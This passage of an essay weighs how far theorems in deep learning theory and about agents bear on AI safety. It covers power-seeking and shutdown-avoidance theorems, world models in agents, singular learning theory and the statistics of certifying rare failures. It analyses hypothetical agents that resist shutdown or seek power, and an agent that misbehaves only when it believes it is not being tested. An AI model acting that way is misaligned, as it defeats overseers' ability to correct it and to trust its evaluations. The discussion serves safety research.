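- informative limits, including infinite width and depth
- simple empirical laws, such as those relating a model's loss to its size
- theories of hyperparameters, including μP
- behaviour that recurs across different architectures and tasks

Learning mechanics would describe how training proceeds and predict averages over many weights or examples. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds, a break with the tradition that produced the vacuous bounds. They concede that theory still plays little part in everyday deep learning.

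In *Quick Paper Review*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan thought Simon and colleagues had made a better case that some theory would exist than that it would be broad or useful. In Chan's view, most results in the area only recover facts that experimenters already knew, with hyperparameter scaling the notable exception. Even there, Chan argued, one could also find the scaling rules by experiment or with a simple toy model. Chan reported that deep learning engineers had not found this theory useful for language models, and also objected that learning mechanics is not meant to explain which algorithm a particular network has learned.

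One reader replied that the theory was impressive, and that its failure to connect with the most advanced language models suggested that the missing explanation lay in the structure of the data. Chan answered that the random-label experiments had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalization must refer to what the network is learning.

Chan partly retracted the criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had thought of μP as the work of one exceptional person, Greg Yang, but after more reading saw that it built on the mean-field limit and on earlier studies at Google Brain of how signals pass through random networks. This research tradition had made cumulative progress and confirmed predictions, and Chan now recommends it to mathematically inclined newcomers.

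Chan's position on generalization did not change. Chan writes in the post that a theory of why overparameterized networks generalize, or of which features they learn, is "far from established", and that the mean-field work doesn't address the puzzles raised by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter. That seems right. The experiments on transfer show that an infinite-width theory can be useful when its assumptions are only roughly true, but they tested a claim about learning rates, not about generalization. When a reader doubted that μP could lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, Chan agreed that μP by itself is not relevant to safety, except that it may discourage people from using the neural tangent kernel as their toy model.

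## What this history predicts for theorems about trained agents

AI safety researchers also prove theorems about agents, meaning systems that take a series of actions to achieve a goal. If the history of deep learning theory is any guide, many of these theorems will be correct and still have little bearing on the agents that developers train. The evidence for this prediction is weak. Generalization bounds and infinite-width limits are only two research programmes, some of the same people worked on both, and both are well known partly because of how they fell short. Both also improved later, the first with non-vacuous bounds and the second with μP. Two cases can't tell us how often a theorem about agents will turn out to matter, but they do show how a correct theorem can miss its target:

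- The number can be trivial. The finite-class bound allowed the small Inception network a generalization gap of 1,910 percentage points.
- A limit can remove the mechanism that matters. In the kernel limit, infinitely wide networks don't learn features, and real networks do.
- The guarantee can cover a modified model. Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1% applies to a network with randomly drawn weights, and the 2026 bounds for reinforcement-learned models and safety judges apply to compressed ones.
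- The guarantee can be an average over one fixed distribution. Even a held-out test only limits the error rate on examples that come from the same source as the test set.

Three results that AI safety researchers often discuss run into these problems to different degrees.

### Optimal policies and power

Many researchers expect agents with very different goals to resist being shut down, because an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily while it is running. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim. It models the environment as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, each with a reward. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time.

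They define the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent can expect from then on, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can pick any of k states and stay there forever. The best of k such numbers is k/(k + 1) on average, so the power is 0.99 with 99 options, 0.75 with three, and 0.5 with only one, as when the agent has been switched off.

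Turner and colleagues determine what "most" reward functions favour by counting the ways of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. Suppose an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and can end up and stay in any of 1,000 states, one of which is shutdown. A reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has 1,000 arrangements, and the optimal policy avoids shutdown in 999 of them.

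The general theorem is weaker than this example. If the outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, then, under some further conditions, at least as many arrangements favour the first action as the second. "Most" can therefore mean little more than half. The action that leads to more power is also not always more likely to be optimal. In one environment, an action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the alternative leads to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

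The theorem covers a different agent from the one developers train. It assumes an optimal policy and a fully observed environment, but Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal and many real tasks are only partially observable. They write that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power." The theorem also gives every arrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but note that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

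Turner later became more critical. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post explaining the paper, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment." His main objection was to the role of the reward function. The theorem is about an agent that maximizes reward, but in real reinforcement learning the training algorithm uses reward as a signal to adjust the weights, and the resulting agent need not aim for reward at all.

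Later papers moved closer to trained agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's decisions from one set of outcomes to another. The result covers many more ways of making decisions, but it still applies to most settings of the parameter, not specifically to the one a developer picks. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) studies how the training process affects incentives to seek power, under its own simplifying assumptions.

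In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such theorems don't support the conclusion people want to draw from them. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal policies accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad adds that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about an agent's designers shows at most that the designers need to use some judgment.

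This seems right as an account of what the theorem proves. But the theorem also counters some critics' suggestion that fears of power-seeking machines come only from projecting human instincts onto them. It derives the tendency to seek power from the structure of the environment and assumes no instincts.

### World models in general agents

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. They hope people can extract this model and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe.

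The environment is again finite and fully observed, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

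√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which half it pursues. For example, suppose an action leads to a certain state with probability P, and the agent must predict whether this will happen at most k times in 100 tries or more than k times. If P is 0.3, a competent agent picks "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k is near 30. We can therefore estimate P from the switching point without looking inside the agent.

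Putting numbers into the formula shows how competent the agent has to be. The last two columns give the largest possible error in percentage points.

| Subgoals (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Error if P is 50% | Error if P is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 50% | 33.3 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 10% | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Someone who always guesses 50% is never wrong by more than 50 points, so the bound of 100 in the first row is vacuous. With 50 subgoals and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is informative about common events but not about rare ones. Guessing that a 1% event never happens is wrong by 1 point, while the bound only guarantees an error of at most 2.1 points. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound improves on a guess of zero only if the agent can handle goals with more than 2,200 subgoals at the same failure rate. The error shrinks faster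 for nearly perfect agents, roughly as 1/n. But Richens and colleagues acknowledge that any agent with a finite horizon can remain ignorant of some sufficiently unlikely transitions, which matters for safety because the worst accidents are often rare.

The failure rate δ is also a worst case over goals, and realistic agents may fail some goals completely. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. However long they trained the agent, it had a failure rate of 1 on some goals at every depth. This makes the denominator in the formula zero, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. Yet a simplified version of the extraction method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n. The experiment is evidence that the conclusion can hold where no proof covers it, at least in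 one very small environment.

"Contain" here means only that the agent's policy encodes the transition probabilities. The theorem does not show that the agent uses them to plan. Richens and colleagues had named the restriction to fully observed environments as a limitation, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses it.

### The free-energy formula

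Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Neural networks are of this kind. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which turns its prior over the weights into a posterior by giving more probability to settings that fit the data. The free energy of a region of weight space is a number that is lower the more posterior probability the region has. For a small region around a locally best setting, Watanabe's formula is approximately

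free energy = n · (average loss on the n examples) + λ · ln n

The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the allowed loss decreases. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that it is smaller when the best settings form a curve or a surface instead of a single point. For example, if a model has two weights and its loss is the square of the first, the second doesn't affect the loss, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

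Under the formula, the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity shifts toward accuracy as data accumulate. Suppose one region has λ = 20 and another has λ = 30, but the loss in the second is lower by 0.01 per example. With 1,000 examples, the second region's free energy is higher by 10 · ln 1,000 − 10, or about 59, so the first, simpler region is more probable by a factor of about e^59. The two regions are equally probable at about 9,100 examples, and with 20,000 the more accurate region is more probable by a factor of about e^101. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes such jumps from one region to another as the typical way that singular models learn.

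The formula would be useful for safety if it predicted when a trained agent switches from one kind of solution to another. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends it to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible reward. But the extended formula still describes a posterior distribution, so it doesn't cover the agents that developers train by gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* calls it a "central open question" whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

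It also relies on a limit. The formula becomes exact as n grows while the network stays the same size, so it drops all terms that don't grow with n, including the effect of the prior. In a large network those terms may be large. If the prior density were 0.006% higher per weight around the more accurate region, the advantage over a million weights would multiply to about e^60, enough to cancel the simpler region's lead at 1,000 examples. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) says that lower-order terms may matter significantly in its own application, learning programs from examples.

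A reader of *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* asked whether singular learning theory had already explained why gradient descent generalizes in overparameterized networks. A defender of the theory said no, because it shows that Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalize badly, but doesn't explain why it generalizes well. The defender also expected the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent to be smaller than it looks. A critic objected that letting the number of training examples, n, go to infinity is the opposite of overparameterization, and guessed that good generalization usually starts before the main terms in the theory's formula outweigh the ones it drops. The defender replied that physicists and statisticians successfully use such approximations at finite n, and that experiments have to decide when they are valid. Both sides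 seem to agree that measuring the relative size of these terms in real networks would settle the matter, but nobody in the exchange had done so.

### Certifying rare failures

Developers who want a guarantee about a particular agent can test it, which works well for common failures and badly for rare ones. If an agent fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes N trials in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ ln 20 / N, or about 3/N. After N trials without a failure, developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/N.

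| Trials without a failure | Failure rate at most | Failures that this allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If each trial takes an hour, three million trials take about 340 years of running time, though developers can run many at once. Ruling out even a single failure takes more trials. To be confident that an agent has at least a 95% chance of completing M tasks without any failure, developers have to test it on about 58 times M tasks first. They also need more trials if they choose between agents. If they test 1,000 candidates and keep one that never failed, the union bound raises the limit on its failure rate from 3/N to 9.9/N.

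Compression bounds don't help here, because a held-out test gives a tighter guarantee. With no errors on 10,000 training examples, the 91-bit description from the safety-judge example would guarantee an error rate of at most 0.66%. A held-out test with no errors on 10,000 examples guarantees a rate of at most 0.03%.

The calculation assumes that the tasks in deployment come from the same distribution as the trials. An agent's actions affect what it encounters next, but the assumption can still hold if each trial is a complete task from start to finish. It fails if deployment brings new conditions. Suppose an agent has passed three million trials, and one task in 1,000 after deployment is of a kind that never came up in testing. The agent might fail on all of these, so the guaranteed upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to about one in 1,000. If no situation is more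 than ten times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate is at most ten times the original bound, but establishing this requires knowing what the agent will encounter.

The problem is worse if the agent misbehaves only when it concludes that nobody is testing it. If it recognizes every test, it will pass any number of trials, and the 3/N bound will hold only for its behaviour in tests. If it fails to recognize 1% of tests, only those trials are informative, so three million trials provide as much evidence as 30,000. The bound on its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test is then 0.01% instead of 0.0001%. Developers can make this correction only if they know how often the agent recognizes a test, which they can't learn from the test results alone.

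### Three checks

The history of the two programmes in deep learning theory suggests some checks for theorems about agents, but nobody has shown that these checks reliably separate useful theorems from irrelevant ones.

The easiest check is to evaluate a theorem's formula for a real system. A few lines of arithmetic show that the finite-class bound is vacuous for Inception and that some convergence proofs need 10^28 units. Singular learning theory allows a similar calculation. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reviews how λ also controls the Bayesian learner's generalization error, which is the extra log loss on new data compared with the best possible prediction. This error is about λ/n when n is large. If λ were d/2, half the number of parameters, the error would be 16.5 for Inception, with its 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 images. Guessing uniformly among ten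 classes has an extra loss of at most ln 10, or 2.3. The formula gives a better result than guessing only if λ is below about 115,000, which is 14% of d/2. λ may well be that small, but checking would require estimating it for the network.

Another check is whether the number moves in the right direction as systems grow. The spectral bounds failed this check because they rose with the size of the training set while the test error fell. Richens and colleagues' bound falls as the agent gets more capable, as did the average error in their experiment. For the power-seeking theorem, one could train agents in environments with increasingly many reachable outcomes and see whether they avoid shutdown more often. The example with 1,000 states suggests they should, if trained agents resemble optimal ones with arbitrary rewards.

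The most revealing check is a control in which the conclusion is known to be false, as it was for networks trained on random labels. If the agent in the earlier environment with 1,000 final states is rewarded only for shutting down, its optimal policy is to shut down, but 999 of the 1,000 arrangements of this reward still favour avoiding shutdown. The count depends on the environment, not the reward the developer chose, just as a VC bound depends on the class, not the labels. The theorem still holds, because it concerns most reward functions, but it can't be used to distinguish an agent that accepts shutdown from one that resists it.

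Richens and colleagues' theorem passes this test because they supplied the control themselves. They proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, so it need not have a world model. Their main bound is also trivial, as it should be, for agents that can handle only one subgoal.

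Random labels are also a natural control for singular learning theory. The best predictor for them is a uniform guess, and a Bayesian learner with enough data would settle on it. Gradient descent instead found networks that memorized all 50,000 labels. A Bayesian learner might memorize them too, since 50,000 examples are few for a network with 1.6 million parameters, so this result isn't a counterexample. But it shows that the large-n formula doesn't describe the situation in which the puzzle about generalization arose.

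A theorem that fails a check can still be useful, as the experiments on μP showed. Even if its assumptions are unrealistic, it can suggest a good experiment, which then provides the evidence.

Proof checkers can't replace any of this. A checker such as Lean verifies that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. It would reject a proof of Than and Phan's bound as stated, because that theorem is false. But it would accept the bound of 1,910 percentage points and the theorem that the tangent kernel stays fixed at infinite width, since both are correct. It can't check whether the assumptions describe a real agent or whether the conclusion is the one that matters for safety.

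### What alignment researchers conclude

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, advises checking, as a minimum test, that an alignment method works in the kernel regime, where all the features are in some sense present from the start. Some methods assume instead that a network builds up its abilities slowly during training, so that overseers can notice and correct a bad tendency while it is still weak.

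Christiano doesn't think passing the kernel-regime test is enough. Real networks are trained on many examples relative to their width and benefit from many training steps, so a method also has to handle long training runs. He would regard a method that worked only in the kernel regime as a hint, and wouldn't expect it to apply directly to ordinary networks. The test still seems worthwhile, because some fine-tuning of language models stays close to the kernel regime, and a method that fails there might also fail on a fine-tuned model.

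Defenders of theorems in alignment research want guarantees that testing can't provide, ones that still hold as systems become more capable, when conditions change, and when something is actively searching for weaknesses. They accept that a theorem with false assumptions is of little use, and propose to begin with assumptions weak enough to hold in the real world, test them, and only then build stronger results. They point to the theory of computation, where we can learn a lot about real computers from idealized machines. A proof that a system is safe whenever some assumption holds is also useful to anyone who is more confident in the assumption than they were in the system's safety, even if the assumption might not hold.

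Their critics reply that people can easily overlook a relevant difference between the mathematics and the system. For example, a proof might treat training as a continuous process, as the derivation of the tangent kernel does. Real training takes steps of finite size, and at an unstable point a single step could send the network towards a different solution from the one in the proof. These critics would rather improve systems through repeated testing, and some think finding the right theorem is harder than proving it. The disagreement depends partly on how many chances developers will get, because theorems are worth more if the first serious failure could be irreversible.

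Other sceptics criticize learning theory itself. They take the random-label experiments to mean that any explanation of generalization has to assume something about the data, and they complain that theorists are reluctant to do so. Supporters of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that can describe their environment only in part, reply that their approach does make such an assumption, namely that the world has regularities an agent can describe and exploit without modelling everything else. This is weaker than assuming that the whole world follows a simple rule, and it can lead to guarantees about an agent's rewards, but it hasn't yet led to an explanation of why neural networks generalize.

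A more pessimistic view is that nobody knows what kind of simplicity gradient descent prefers. Suppose the labels are the parity of a small, hidden subset of the input bits, and a few labels are wrong. The rule is short, but networks have great difficulty finding it unless the subset is tiny. Yet networks have learned to predict the shapes of proteins, a problem for which decades of research had found no simple rule. So a short rule can be hard to learn, and networks can succeed without a rule that people would recognize as simple. On this view, theorists need a better account of which solutions training finds before they can predict whether an agent that behaved well in training has learned to behave well or has learned something else that looked the same on the training data.
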